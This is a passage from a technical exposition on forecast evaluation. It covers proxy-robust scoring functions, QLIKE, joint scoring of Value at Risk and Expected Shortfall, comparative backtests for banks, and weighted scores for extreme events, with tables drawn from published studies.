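Hoga and Dimitriadis call a score "exactly robust" if every such proxy preserves the expected difference. A score is "ordering robust" if every such proxy preserves the ranking, even if the difference changes. Patton had already studied ordering robustness for volatility forecasts. Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that, among strictly consistent scores, the two classes coincide and consist of the Bregman functions, although the definition of ordering robustness seems to allow a large difference to shrink until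 it is hard to detect.

Only forecasts of the mean can be ranked robustly in this sense. If a score preserves the ranking, the true value of the functional must still get the best expected score when the proxy replaces the outcome. Two distributions with the same mean must then have the same functional value, but they can have different medians. For quantiles, exact robustness requires the proxy to have the same distribution as the outcome. Hoga and Dimitriadis therefore urge "extreme caution" in reading published comparisons that apply absolute error to mismeasured inflation or GDP growth.

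The distortion can be small. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome is symmetric, so the mean and median coincide, and two forecasts have equal expected absolute errors. Adding noise with half the outcome's variance creates a false difference of only 0.005. The effect on the test took between 5,000 and 20,000 observations to show, but a longer record makes the error worse because the test becomes more likely to find a difference that does not exist.

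A noisy proxy also reduces power, the probability of detecting a real difference. Hoga and Dimitriadis checked this by comparing forecasts of US GDP growth from 1985 to 2019 made one, two and four quarters ahead. The later forecasts should be better because the forecasters know more, and they always had lower average squared errors. The evidence was stronger with revised data, as the latest GDP figures gave a smaller p-value than the first release in all 12 comparisons.

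They could not test directly whether the GDP proxies were unbiased, because true growth is unknown. They tested whether six proxies differed predictably from one another, and found evidence of this in only 2 of 75 tests at the 5% level. These tests would not detect a bias common to all six.

### Why QLIKE can detect what squared error misses

Volatility forecasts are unusual because a proxy can be better than the outcome itself for judging them. If an asset's expected daily return is zero, its squared daily return is an unbiased but very noisy outcome to compare with a variance forecast. Realized variance, the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day, can have the same conditional mean with much less noise.

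In *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, Holzmann and Klar (2022) simulated 1,000 daily variance forecasts from each of several models. The true process was a GARCH model, in which each day's variance depends on the previous day's variance and squared return. The competing ARCH models use only the last one, two or seven squared returns. The table shows Diebold-Mariano statistics, where positive values favour the first model named.

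| Score and proxy | GARCH against ARCH(1) | GARCH against ARCH(7) | ARCH(7) against ARCH(1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error, squared return | 0.79 | 0.98 | −0.19 |
| Squared error, realized variance | 3.98 | 3.51 | 2.47 |
| QLIKE, realized variance | 5.59 | 4.39 | 3.64 |

With squared returns as the proxy for variance, squared error can't distinguish the true model from a crude one after 1,000 days. Using realized variance instead makes the difference clear, and scoring with QLIKE makes it clearer still. These results come from one simulated series, but Holzmann and Klar report that further simulations gave similar results. In their 1,261 days of Bitcoin returns, the better proxy made little difference under squared error but considerably increased power under QLIKE.

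QLIKE's advantage comes from how it weights days. Suppose an asset's variance is 1 on 90% of days and 10 on the rest, and returns are normal. One forecaster always reports the true variance and another always reports 50% too much. The first has the better expected score under both QLIKE and squared error. QLIKE gives the same percentage mistake equal weight every day, but squared error gives it 100 times as much weight on a volatile day. Volatile days therefore produce 92% of the expected difference in squared error between the forecasters, and almost all of the variance in that difference.

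With squared returns as the outcome, the signal reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 1,060 days under squared error and about 160 under QLIKE. If the variance were 1 every day, it would take about 120 days under squared error and still 160 under QLIKE. Which score is more powerful therefore depends on the data, and an evaluator who tries both and reports the significant one has a false positive rate above 5%.

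### Testing every consistent score at once

A significant result under one score doesn't establish dominance, which depends on every threshold of the Murphy diagram. Looking for thresholds where two curves differ significantly is unreliable, because with enough thresholds some difference will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so the test becomes very strict when there are hundreds.

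*Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2022) tests a whole family of scores together. The null hypothesis is that forecaster A is at least as good as B under every score in the family. The test computes a Diebold-Mariano statistic for each score, takes the largest one in B's favour, and uses the block bootstrap to find how large that maximum could be by chance. Scores with neighbouring thresholds give similar results, and the bootstrap accounts for this.

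They also applied the test to quantile forecasts for many portfolios of the same 30 assets. In simulations with 2,000 days and 31 portfolios, it detected a real difference 65% of the time, compared with 62% for a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 portfolios, the detection rates were 64% and 15%.

Comparing forecasts under every consistent score can still reduce a test's power. In another simulation with 2,000 days, an ordinary test using the pinball loss detected the advantage of a GARCH model over RiskMetrics, a weighted average of past squared returns, 49% of the time. The test over all thresholds detected it only 13% to 15% of the time.

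Barendse and Patton run the test in both directions. They say B dominates A if B is significantly better under at least one scoring function and A is significantly better under none. If each is significantly better under some scoring function, there is no overall ranking, and if neither is under any, the test is inconclusive. For the 5% quantile of daily returns on 30 US industry portfolios from 1998 to 2017, GARCH dominated a simple 250-day sample quantile in all 30 cases. Against RiskMetrics, GARCH dominated in two cases and RiskMetrics in three, with no significant difference in the other 25.

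"Dominates" overstates the result, because failing to find a threshold where A wins doesn't prove that none exists. Under the two-way procedure, RiskMetrics counts as dominant for the transportation portfolio, even though GARCH is significantly better in individual tests at thresholds around −1. Barendse and Patton describe the procedure as informative rather than a formal test of dominance.

### Many horizons, variables and places

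The same problem arises when an evaluator uses one score but compares forecasts at many horizons or places. If two forecasters are equally good at eight horizons and the results are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight tests at the 10% level will be significant.

Pohle and colleagues construct confidence bands that have a stated probability of containing all the true values at once. They apply the bands to skill scores, which give the percentage by which a forecast reduces a benchmark's expected score. For eight horizons, the simplest 90% band extends 2.50 standard errors either side of each estimate, compared with 1.64 for a single comparison.

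The paper's first application tests whether it helps to let a macroeconomic model's parameters change over time, using forecasts of US growth, inflation and the federal funds rate for 116 quarters from 1991 to 2019.

| Forecast | Estimated improvement | 90% band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means, all horizons and variables together | 1.8% | −14.4% to 18% |
| Full distributions, all together | 6.2% | −2.3% to 14.7% |
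| Means, one quarter ahead, all variables | 13.4% | 0.3% to 26.5% |
| Mean federal funds rate, one quarter ahead | 32.2% | 11.1% to 53.2% |

A test of the first row would show only that the difference is not significant. The band also shows that the data are compatible with a large improvement or a large deterioration.

The second application compares European temperature forecasts for 2022 from Pangu-Weather, an AI model published in 2023, with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Pangu-Weather gives single numbers, so a statistical method turned them into distributions based on the model's past errors. The resulting forecasts were significantly better than the ensemble up to about 100 hours ahead and significantly worse beyond about 150 hours. Pohle and colleagues also mapped the results for 35,200 grid points but treat them as exploratory,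 because the theory assumes that the number of comparisons is small relative to the length of the record.

### Checking the results every month

A Diebold-Mariano test is valid when run once, at a date fixed in advance. If two forecasts are equally good, an evaluator who tests at the 5% level at five equally spaced dates and stops at the first significant result will still declare a winner about 14% of the time.

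One way to allow unlimited checks is to treat the comparison as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each month by $1+0.016\,d_t$, where $d_t$ is the clerk's squared error minus the planner's. If the planner is no better than the clerk in any month, given the past, the capital is not expected to grow, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the evaluator looks.

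In the 40-month record above, the capital reaches only 3.7. At that growth rate it would take about 92 months to reach 20, whereas a one-sided 5% test planned for month 40 would narrowly reject the null hypothesis. Being free to stop at any time therefore more than doubles the number of months needed here. The bet size must also be fixed beforehand or depend only on past months, and score differences must have a known limit so that the capital can't become negative.

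Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, developed sequential tests for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events that don't require a long record or a stable process. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, compare average performance so far instead of performance in every period. Their confidence intervals for the average expected score difference are valid at all times simultaneously, even if the forecasters' relative skill changes.

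### Finding out why one score is lower

An average score combines two kinds of weakness. A forecaster may know little, or may know a lot but report it badly. Dimitriadis and Puke separate the two by splitting the average score into three parts:

$$\bar S=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. A straight line, fitted using the same score, predicts the outcome from the original forecast, and its predictions serve as corrected forecasts. Miscalibration is how much the correction improves the score, and discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant one.

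The cautious planner, who forecasts 3.5 parts in overhaul months and 1.5 in others, has an expected squared error of 15.75. Doubling the forecast and subtracting 2.5 gives the correct 4.5 and 0.5, with an expected squared error of 14.75. The planner's miscalibration is therefore 1 and discrimination is 4, so the expected squared error is 1 − 4 + 18.75 = 15.75. The clerk's miscalibration and discrimination are both zero.

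Such decompositions are old, but evaluators had no general test for whether two forecasters differ in one component until Dimitriadis and Puke provided one. Neither component can be negative, so its estimate does not follow a normal distribution when the true value is zero. Dimitriadis and Puke therefore combine tests for the zero and positive cases, which makes the procedure cautious. In simulations where the forecasters differed in only one component, it still detected the difference more often than the Diebold-Mariano test.

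One study compared the inflation forecasts of the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Michigan survey of consumers over 154 quarters from 1982 to 2020. The two don't differ significantly in squared error (p = 0.284) or in miscalibration. But the professionals discriminate significantly better between high and low inflation (p = 0.037), and the study can't reject the hypothesis that the consumers don't discriminate at all. The evidence is moderate, since this is one of three tests on the same data and the sample excludes the high inflation after the pandemic.

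The second application covers 3,617 daily forecasts for S&P 500 futures from 2008 to 2022. The HAR model uses intraday realized variance, GARCH uses daily returns, and historical simulation uses the sample quantile of the last 250 days. The calibration p-value comes from a separate test of whether the fitted line leaves the forecasts unchanged.

| Forecast | Average score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Calibration p-value |
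| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance, HAR | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 0.001 |
| Variance, GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 0.991 |
| 1% quantile, HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| 1% quantile, GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| 1% quantile, historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

The variance scores are QLIKE and the quantile scores are pinball losses. For both targets, HAR has the best average score but fails the calibration test. Historical simulation passes the test but has by far the worst score, because its forecasts react slowly to changing risk. All the differences in average score are significant at the 1% level except the one between HAR and GARCH for the quantile. Bank regulators rely mainly on calibration checks for such forecasts, so they could reward a bank for choosing the least informative of the three models.

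## How can forecasts of tail risk be compared?

In a year of about 250 trading days, a bank can expect only two or three losses above the 99% quantile of its loss distribution. Forecasting the size of these losses therefore requires a model, and models that give similar forecasts for ordinary days can give different ones for the worst days.

*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) fits two models to daily S&P 500 returns from 1980 to 2012. Both use the same formula for how volatility changes from day to day, but one assumes normally distributed shocks and the other assumes shocks with a t distribution, which has heavier tails. The table gives each model's forecasts, in dollars, for the next day's loss on a $1,000,000 portfolio.

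| Forecast | Normal | t | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98.5% quantile | 19,070 | 19,868 | 4% |
| 99.75% quantile | 24,827 | 29,823 | 20% |
| Average loss in the worst 3% of cases | 19,956 | 21,699 | 9% |
| Average loss in the worst 0.5% of cases | 25,595 | 32,049 | 25% |

The further into the tail a forecast goes, the more it depends on the model. Kou and Peng argue that this model uncertainty makes elicitability valuable. If the data can't determine the shape of the tail, banks will use different procedures, and a regulator needs a way to tell which forecasts are better.

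### Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall

Value at Risk (VaR) at level $p$ is the $p$-quantile of the loss distribution, or the smallest one if there are several. Losses count as positive numbers here, although some papers reverse the sign. Expected Shortfall (ES) at level $p$ is the average loss in the worst $1-p$ of cases, which is also the average of all the higher quantiles:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p=\frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_r\,dr.$$

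VaR is the loss at which the tail begins, and ES is the average loss in the tail. If every loss beyond the 99% VaR doubled, the 99% ES would double but the 99% VaR would stay the same.

In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed basing the capital for trading losses on ES at 97.5% instead of VaR at 99%. It adopted the change in its 2019 standard for market risk. For a standard normal loss, ES and VaR at these levels are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 respectively. For a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, ES is 3.99 and VaR is 3.75, so a bank with heavy-tailed losses needs more capital under ES.

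### Why ES cannot be scored alone

Expected shortfall (ES) fails the mixture test for elicitability. A short calculation shows this at the 50% level, where ES is the average loss in the worse half of cases.

| Loss | VaR | ES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 0 with probability 0.75, 2 with probability 0.25 | 0 | (0 + 2)/2 = 1 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 1 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 |

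The mixture gives a loss of 0 with probability 0.375, 1 with probability 0.5 and 2 with probability 0.125. Its worse half therefore consists of all the losses of 2 and three quarters of the losses of 1.

As with the variance, a strictly consistent scoring function would have to give the forecast 1 a better expected score than 1.25 under both of the first two distributions, and therefore also under their mixture, where 1.25 is correct.

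The failure occurs because the two distributions have different VaRs. Half of the second distribution's tail consists of zeros, and mixing in the certain loss of 1 pushes those zeros out of the tail. If two distributions have the same VaR and ES, their mixture also has that VaR and ES. This suggests asking the forecaster for both VaR and ES.

### A score for the pair

Fissler and Ziegel proved that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair, for loss distributions with a finite mean and a unique quantile at the chosen level. The construction starts from a quantity that depends on the reported VaR $v$ and the actual loss $y$:

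$$Z(v,y)=v+\frac{(y-v)^+}{1-p}.$$

Here $(y-v)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $v$, or 0 if it does not. Raising $v$ by one unit adds 1 to $Z$ and subtracts $1/(1-p)$ when the loss exceeds $v$. These effects balance on average when the loss exceeds $v$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected value of $Z$ is lowest when $v$ is the true VaR. The minimum equals VaR plus the average excess over VaR in the tail, which is ES.

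ES is therefore the lowest value of an expected score, and VaR is the forecast that attains it. Similarly, the mean attains the lowest expected squared error, which is the variance. *Elicitability of Range Value at Risk* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2019) credits to Frongillo and Kash and to Brehmer the general result that such a minimum is elicitable together with its minimiser.

Once $v$ is right, ES is simply the mean of $Z$, so a score for means can evaluate it. QLIKE without its constant terms is $\log x + y/x$. Replacing the outcome with $Z$ and the forecast with the reported ES, $e$, gives

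$$S(v,e,y)=\log e+\frac{1}{e}\left(v+\frac{(y-v)^+}{1-p}\right).$$

This score works if ES is positive. The expected score is $\log e + M(v)/e$, where $M(v)$ is the expectation of $Z(v,Y)$. For any $e$, the second term is smallest when $v$ is the true VaR. With that $v$, the expected score is $\log e+\mathrm{ES}/e$, which is lowest when $e$ is the true ES. The score is therefore strictly consistent for the pair of VaR and ES.

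Suppose a bank reports a VaR of 2 and an ES of 2.5 at the 97.5% level. Any loss up to 2 gives a score of 1.72. A loss of 3 gives 17.72, because the excess over VaR is multiplied by 40 and divided by the ES. A few bad days therefore account for most of the difference between two banks' average scores.

Under regularity conditions, every strictly consistent score for the pair of VaR and ES consists of a term for VaR and a Bregman-type term that compares $e$ with $Z$. Fissler and Ziegel point out that none of these scores splits into one score for VaR and another for ES. The pair is a counterexample to Frongillo and Kash's conjecture that a non-elicitable quantity can belong to an elicitable list only if the list is a transformation of elicitable quantities, as the mean and variance are.

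Acerbi and Székely had already proposed a joint score in 2014. It contains a constant $W$ and works only if ES is always less than $W$ times VaR, so the evaluator must know a bound on the tail in advance. They had shown only that the expected score has a local minimum at the true pair, and Fissler and Ziegel's theorem completed the proof that this minimum is global.

### What a better joint score implies

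A lower score for the pair does not always mean a better ES forecast. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. At the 97.5% level, VaR is 3.69 and ES is 4.69. The table gives the excess score of four reports under the logarithmic joint score above.

| Reported VaR | Reported ES | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.69 (correct) | 6 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 4.69 (correct) | 0.581 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.482 |
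| 2 | 7.41 | 0.458 |

When the reported VaR is 2, the expectation of $Z$ is 7.41 instead of 4.69, so 7.41 becomes the best value to report for ES. The true ES gets the worst score of the three reports with that VaR. No joint score can entirely avoid such reversals, because ES is not elicitable by itself.

Some weaker guarantees hold for the logarithmic score. If two forecasters report the same ES and their VaRs err in the same direction, the one whose VaR is closer to the true value never has the higher expected score, because $M$ is convex. If both report the correct VaR, the same is true of ES forecasts that err in the same direction.

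The expected score also never falls as the report moves away from the true pair in a straight line. Let $V$ and $E$ be the true values and consider the report $v=V+sa$, $e=E+sb$, with $s$ growing from 0. Write $m(s)=M(v)-E$. For a smooth loss distribution, the derivative of the expected score with respect to $s$, multiplied by $e^2$, is

$$sb^2+E\,m'(s)+b\,\big(s\,m'(s)-m(s)\big).$$

The function $m$ is convex with a minimum of 0 at $s=0$, so $m$, $m'$ and $sm'-m$ are all at least zero. If $b$ is positive or zero, the expression therefore has no negative terms. If $b$ is negative, the expression equals $sb^2+e\,m'(s)+|b|\,m(s)$, which also has no negative terms. Halving both errors therefore can't worsen a forecaster's expected score, whereas it could under the joint score for a mean and a variance.

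Kou and Peng regard the missing guarantee as a serious defect. In their example, the loss is normal with mean −1.5 and standard deviation 1, so the 97.5% VaR is 0.460 and the ES is 0.838. A bank reports the correct VaR and an ES that is too low. The regulator's benchmark model has the correct ES and a VaR that is too low by the same percentage. Under the joint score that Kou and Peng examine, the bank beats the benchmark even if it understates ES by as much as 45%. (At 45%, its reported ES would be almost equal to its VaR.)

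That result depends on the score. With errors of 20%, the bank narrowly beats the benchmark under Kou and Peng's score, with an excess of 0.0031 against 0.0034. Under the logarithmic score the benchmark wins, with 0.013 against the bank's 0.027. Kou and Peng also consider a bank with losses 15 times as large, for which their score barely changes with the reported ES. The logarithmic score doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all amounts by 15 adds the same constant to every score.

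Under any joint score for value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES), a large enough error in the VaR forecast can outweigh a small error in the ES forecast. A regulator who cares only about ES therefore cannot treat the ranking as a ranking of ES forecasts.

### Testing one model or choosing between two

After Gneiting showed that ES is not elicitable, some people concluded that regulators could not backtest ES forecasts, or check them against actual losses. Acerbi and Székely disputed this in 2014, arguing that elicitability matters for choosing between models but not for testing one. A test checks whether a single bank's forecasts are compatible with its losses, without ranking them against other forecasts.

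Kou and Peng describe three tests of ES. The first two examine the losses beyond VaR and assume that VaR has already passed a separate test, while the third examines the whole loss distribution. In each test, the evaluator needs losses simulated from the bank's model to judge how extreme the test statistic is. The bank must therefore supply a full model of its losses, not just its VaR and ES forecasts.

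Kou and Peng object that such tests are indirect. The null hypothesis concerns the distribution, so a rejection could mean either that ES is wrong or that the model has the right ES but the wrong distribution shape. By contrast, counting the days when losses exceed VaR tests the reported VaR directly.

A simpler check of ES uses the difference $e-Z(v,Y)$, which has expectation zero if a bank's VaR and ES are both correct. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives this difference as part of the identification function for the pair. An evaluator can average it over the record and test whether its expectation is zero, without simulation.

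This check can also raise a false alarm if the reported VaR is wrong. In the exponential example, a bank that reports a VaR of 2 and the correct ES of 4.69 will find that $Z$ averages 7.41, as if its ES were far too low. However, the expectation of $Z$ is never below the true ES, whatever VaR the bank reports, so a bank cannot hide an understated ES by misreporting its VaR, which is the manipulation a regulator has most reason to fear.

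Nolde and Ziegel argued in 2017 that regulators should add comparative backtests to the traditional ones. Passing a traditional test gives a bank no reason to improve its forecasts further. A model that reacts slowly can also pass while a more informative one fails. In the forecasts for S&P 500 futures, historical simulation passed and HAR failed. A comparative backtest uses a Diebold-Mariano test to compare the scores of the bank's model with those of a benchmark, such as a standard model chosen by the regulator.

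The result of a comparison depends on who bears the burden of proof. Kou and Peng describe two null hypotheses, proposed by Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, that cover both possibilities.

| Null hypothesis | Consequence of rejecting it |
| --- | --- |
| The bank's model is at least as good as the benchmark | The bank fails (red) |
| The bank's model is no better than the benchmark | The bank passes (green) |

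If the evidence rejects neither hypothesis, the bank is in a yellow zone, and the regulator has to decide what to do.

Comparative backtests may often give a yellow result because tail losses are rare. Suppose daily losses are independent and standard normal, the benchmark gives the correct VaR and ES at the 97.5% level, and the bank reports both 10% too low. Under the logarithmic joint score, the expected score difference reaches 1.96 standard errors only after about 2,300 trading days, or nine years. If both numbers are 30% too low, it takes about 200 trading days, which is less than a year.

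Scores can also be used to test a single model, so testing and comparing are less distinct than the dispute suggests. Bellini, Negri and Pyatkova (2019) proposed such a test in *Backtesting VaR and expectiles with realized scores*. If the model is right, its average score should follow a known distribution, so an average that is too high is evidence against the model. In simulations, this test detected errors in the mean more often than a test that counts violations. They derived the distribution for independent normal and uniform data, so the method requires both the reported number and assumptions about the shape of the loss distribution.

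Acerbi and Székely were right that ES can be tested without being elicitable. Elicitability is still relevant to regulation, because banks and regulators also have to choose between models, and several models may pass the same test. The 2019 Basel standard bases capital on ES but backtests models by counting the days on which losses exceed VaR, so the main test evaluates a different risk measure from the one that determines capital.

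### Replacing ES with an elicitable measure

A regulator could choose a risk measure that is elicitable on its own instead of scoring ES together with VaR. Kou and Peng recommend median shortfall, the median of the losses in the tail. Half of the tail losses exceed it, so the median shortfall at 97.5% is the 98.75% VaR. Kou and Peng prove that only quantiles and the mean are elicitable among risk measures that satisfy a set of axioms from the theory of choice under uncertainty.

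They also favour median shortfall because it depends less on the choice of model. At the 97.5% level, switching from the normal to the t distribution raises their S&P 500 forecast by $1,111 for median shortfall and $2,104 for ES. But if the t distribution is right, the tail is more dangerous than the normal model implies, and median shortfall reflects less of that added danger than ES does.

Median shortfall also shares the main theoretical weakness of VaR, which is that it is not coherent. A risk measure is coherent if it has four properties:

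- **Monotonicity:** a position that never loses less than another has at least as high a risk.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain loss of 10 raises the risk by 10.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling a position doubles its risk.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR can violate subadditivity. Suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise lose nothing. The chance that at least one defaults is 7.84%.

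| Measure | One loan | Two loans, added separately | Two loans, measured together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VaR at 95% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| ES at 95% | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |
| 0.99-expectile | 80.5 | 161 | 91.2 |

VaR assigns no risk to each loan on its own but some risk to the diversified portfolio. Critics of VaR regard this failure of subadditivity as a fundamental flaw, because a bank could appear safer by splitting up its positions. Kou and Peng reply that VaR is subadditive in most situations that matter in practice, and that a merger of two banks can create risk instead of reducing it.

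Expectiles are both coherent and elicitable, provided that losses above the forecast get at least as much weight as losses below it. Brehmer presents them as one solution to the problem that VaR and ES each have only one of these properties, VaR being elicitable and ES coherent. *Coherence and elicitability* had shown that, among measures that depend only on the loss distribution, such expectiles are the only single-number measures with both.

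However, an expectile is harder to explain. If a bank holds capital equal to the 0.99-expectile of its loss, the expected amount by which the capital exceeds the loss is 99 times the expected amount by which the loss exceeds the capital. A manager cannot tell from this ratio how often losses will exceed the capital or how large they will be when they do.

The expectile also depends on the good outcomes. If one of the loans earns 50 when the borrower repays, its 0.99-expectile falls from 80.5 to 70.7, although the average loss in the worst 4% of cases is still 100. Some regulators might accept that profits in good years offset losses in bad ones, but a regulator who wants to know only how bad the bad years are would find the expectile misleading.

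### Other tail measures

Fissler and colleagues asked which measures of the tail can be scored in the same way as ES. A tail risk measure depends only on the losses beyond a given quantile. To calculate one, you keep only those losses, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and apply an ordinary functional, which they call the generator. The mean generates ES, and the median generates median shortfall.

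A tail risk measure is elicitable together with its quantile if its generator, the risk measure applied to the tail distribution, is elicitable and has a consistent score that satisfies a monotonicity condition. Conversely, joint elicitability requires an elicitable generator. The tail standard deviation is therefore not elicitable together with the quantile alone, because the standard deviation is not elicitable.

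One new example is the **tail expectile**, which is an expectile of the losses in the tail. If the worst 5% of losses are 100 and 200 with equal frequency, ES is 150 and the tail expectile with weight 0.9 is 190. The tail expectile gives more weight to the worst part of the tail and, unlike an ordinary expectile, does not depend on profits on good days. However, it still has to be scored together with VaR, so it lacks the ordinary expectile's main advantage of being scorable on its own.

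Fissler and Ziegel studied **Range Value at Risk**, which averages the quantiles between two levels, such as 95% and 99%. It leaves out the most extreme quantiles, which are the hardest to estimate, and it exists even if the losses have no finite mean. It is not elicitable alone, but it is elicitable together with the quantiles at its two ends. The choice of scores is narrower than for VaR and ES, and with essentially all of them, the ranking of forecasts can depend on the unit of currency.

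Ince, Moresco and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing elicitable risk measures*, work in the opposite direction. They start with a score and examine the risk measure that minimises its expectation, so the measure is elicitable by construction. Their scores multiply two functions:

$$S(x,y)=\phi(|x-y|)\,\mu(x,y).$$

The first function is convex and grows with the size of the error. The second lies between 0 and 1 and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The properties of the two functions determine those of the risk measure. For example, the measure is translation invariant if $\mu$ depends only on the difference between forecast and outcome.

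The approach covers quantiles, expectiles and all elicitable measures that are convex, meaning that the risk of a weighted average of two positions never exceeds the same weighted average of their risks. It also produces measures that are convex but not coherent. An older example is the entropic risk measure, $\frac{1}{a}\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{aY}$. With $a=0.01$, a loan of 100 that defaults with probability 0.04 has a risk of 6.6, and a loan of 200 with the same default probability has a risk of 22.8. Doubling the loan more than triples the risk, so the measure violates positive homogeneity, but it may suit a lender who could absorb the smaller loss and not the larger one.

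## What can scores not reveal about the extreme tail?

Every quantile below the 100% level is elicitable, so in principle an evaluator can rank forecasts of a loss that occurs once in a hundred days or once in ten thousand. But extreme outcomes are rare, and evaluators are tempted to look only at the cases where one occurred. Some properties of the tail have no strictly consistent score, however much data there is.

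### Too few days in the tail

Suppose daily losses are independent and standard normal. One forecaster reports the true 99% quantile, 2.33. Another reports 1.96, which is the 97.5% quantile, so losses exceed it two and a half times as often as they should. The table compares their scores under the pinball loss.

| Loss on the day | Share of days | Rival's score minus the true quantile's |
| --- | --- | --- |
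| Up to 1.96 | 97.5% | −0.004 |
| 1.96 to 2.33 | 1.5% | −0.004 to 0.363 |
| Above 2.33 | 1% | 0.363 |

On 97.5% of days the rival does slightly better. The true quantile makes up for this on a few bad days, and its expected advantage is 0.0024 a day. The standard deviation of the daily difference is 0.043, about 18 times as large. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about

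$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\times 0.0430}{0.0024}\right)^2\approx 2{,}000$$

days, or eight years of trading. If the target is the 99.9% quantile and the rival reports the 99.75% quantile, the number rises to about 20,600 days, which is more than 80 years.

At still higher levels, every forecast may lie above every observation. Gandy, Jana and Veraart (2020) point out in *Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles* that the lowest forecast then always has the smallest pinball loss. They consider a record of 7,500 observations and a quantile that outcomes exceed once in 15,000 observations on average. The true quantile lies above the whole record with probability 0.61, and any forecast between the record's maximum and the true quantile then has a smaller loss than the true quantile.

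### Judging forecasters after a disaster

If an evaluator scored the warehouse's forecasters only in months when parts sold, someone who always forecast 10 would get a perfect score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that people often judge forecasters this way in public debate. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, though the scientists won their final appeal in 2015. If people judge forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster is a good strategy, and a skilful forecaster who doesn't exaggerate will look bad.

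Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster reports the predictable part, the "unconditional" forecaster always reports 0, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, outcomes above 1.64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
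| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. When an outcome is that high, most of it usually came from the unpredictable part. Among outcomes of 2, for example, the perfect forecasts average 0.67 and the extremist's average 3.17, which is slightly nearer. By Gneiting's weighting theorem, a forecaster scored only on outcomes above 1.64 does best by forecasting the mean of the predictive distribution above 1.64. The extremist's advantage on the highest outcomes shrinks as outcomes become more predictable, and with a strong enough signal the perfect forecaster scores better there too.

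The same bias appears in ordinary business. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether anyone had predicted the rush. Even a well-calibrated forecast will tend to be too low on such days.

Selecting cases by the forecast instead creates other loopholes. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines a weather agency that wants to know whether an expensive system, B, predicts heavy rain better than an automated one, A. B has access to A's forecast before issuing its own.

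- If the agency scores only the hours in which either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B can forecast exactly 20 whenever it expects that number to beat A's forecast. This brings the hour into the comparison.
- If the agency scores only the hours in which A forecasts at least 20 mm, A's developers can cap their forecasts at 19.9, and no comparison ever takes place.

### Scores that emphasise a region

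Taggart's solution is to keep every case and change the weights on the thresholds. To emphasise heavy rain, the evaluator can keep squared error's weight of 2 at thresholds above some value $a$ and set it to zero below. The resulting score is

$$S_a(x,y)=(y-a)_+^2-(x-a)_+^2-2(x-a)_+(y-x),$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. It is a Bregman function with $\phi(x)=(x-a)_+^2$, so it is consistent for the mean.

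| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Score with $a=20$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 mm | 30 mm | 225 | 100 |
| 30 mm | 15 mm | 225 | 200 |
| 5 mm | 15 mm | 100 | 0 |

The score counts the false alarm in the second row, which an evaluator who looked only at heavy rainfall would have dropped. Two forecasts below 20 mm always tie unless the evaluator also gives the lower thresholds a small positive weight. Taggart gives the same construction for quantiles and expectiles.

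With $a=1.64$, the three forecasters in the simulation have expected scores of 0.0155 (perfect), 0.0156 (unconditional) and 3.32 (extremist). The extremist now correctly ranks last. The other two nearly tie because the perfect forecaster's forecast of the mean exceeds 1.64 only 0.2% of the time. Someone interested in extremes would probably learn more by asking forecasters for a high quantile instead of the mean.

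Region-weighted scores can also show differences that an overall average hides. Taggart simulated 10,000 forecasts from two systems, one more accurate for outcomes below 10 and the other for outcomes above 10.

| Score | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Part from thresholds below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Part from thresholds of 10 and above | 3.53 | 1.36 |

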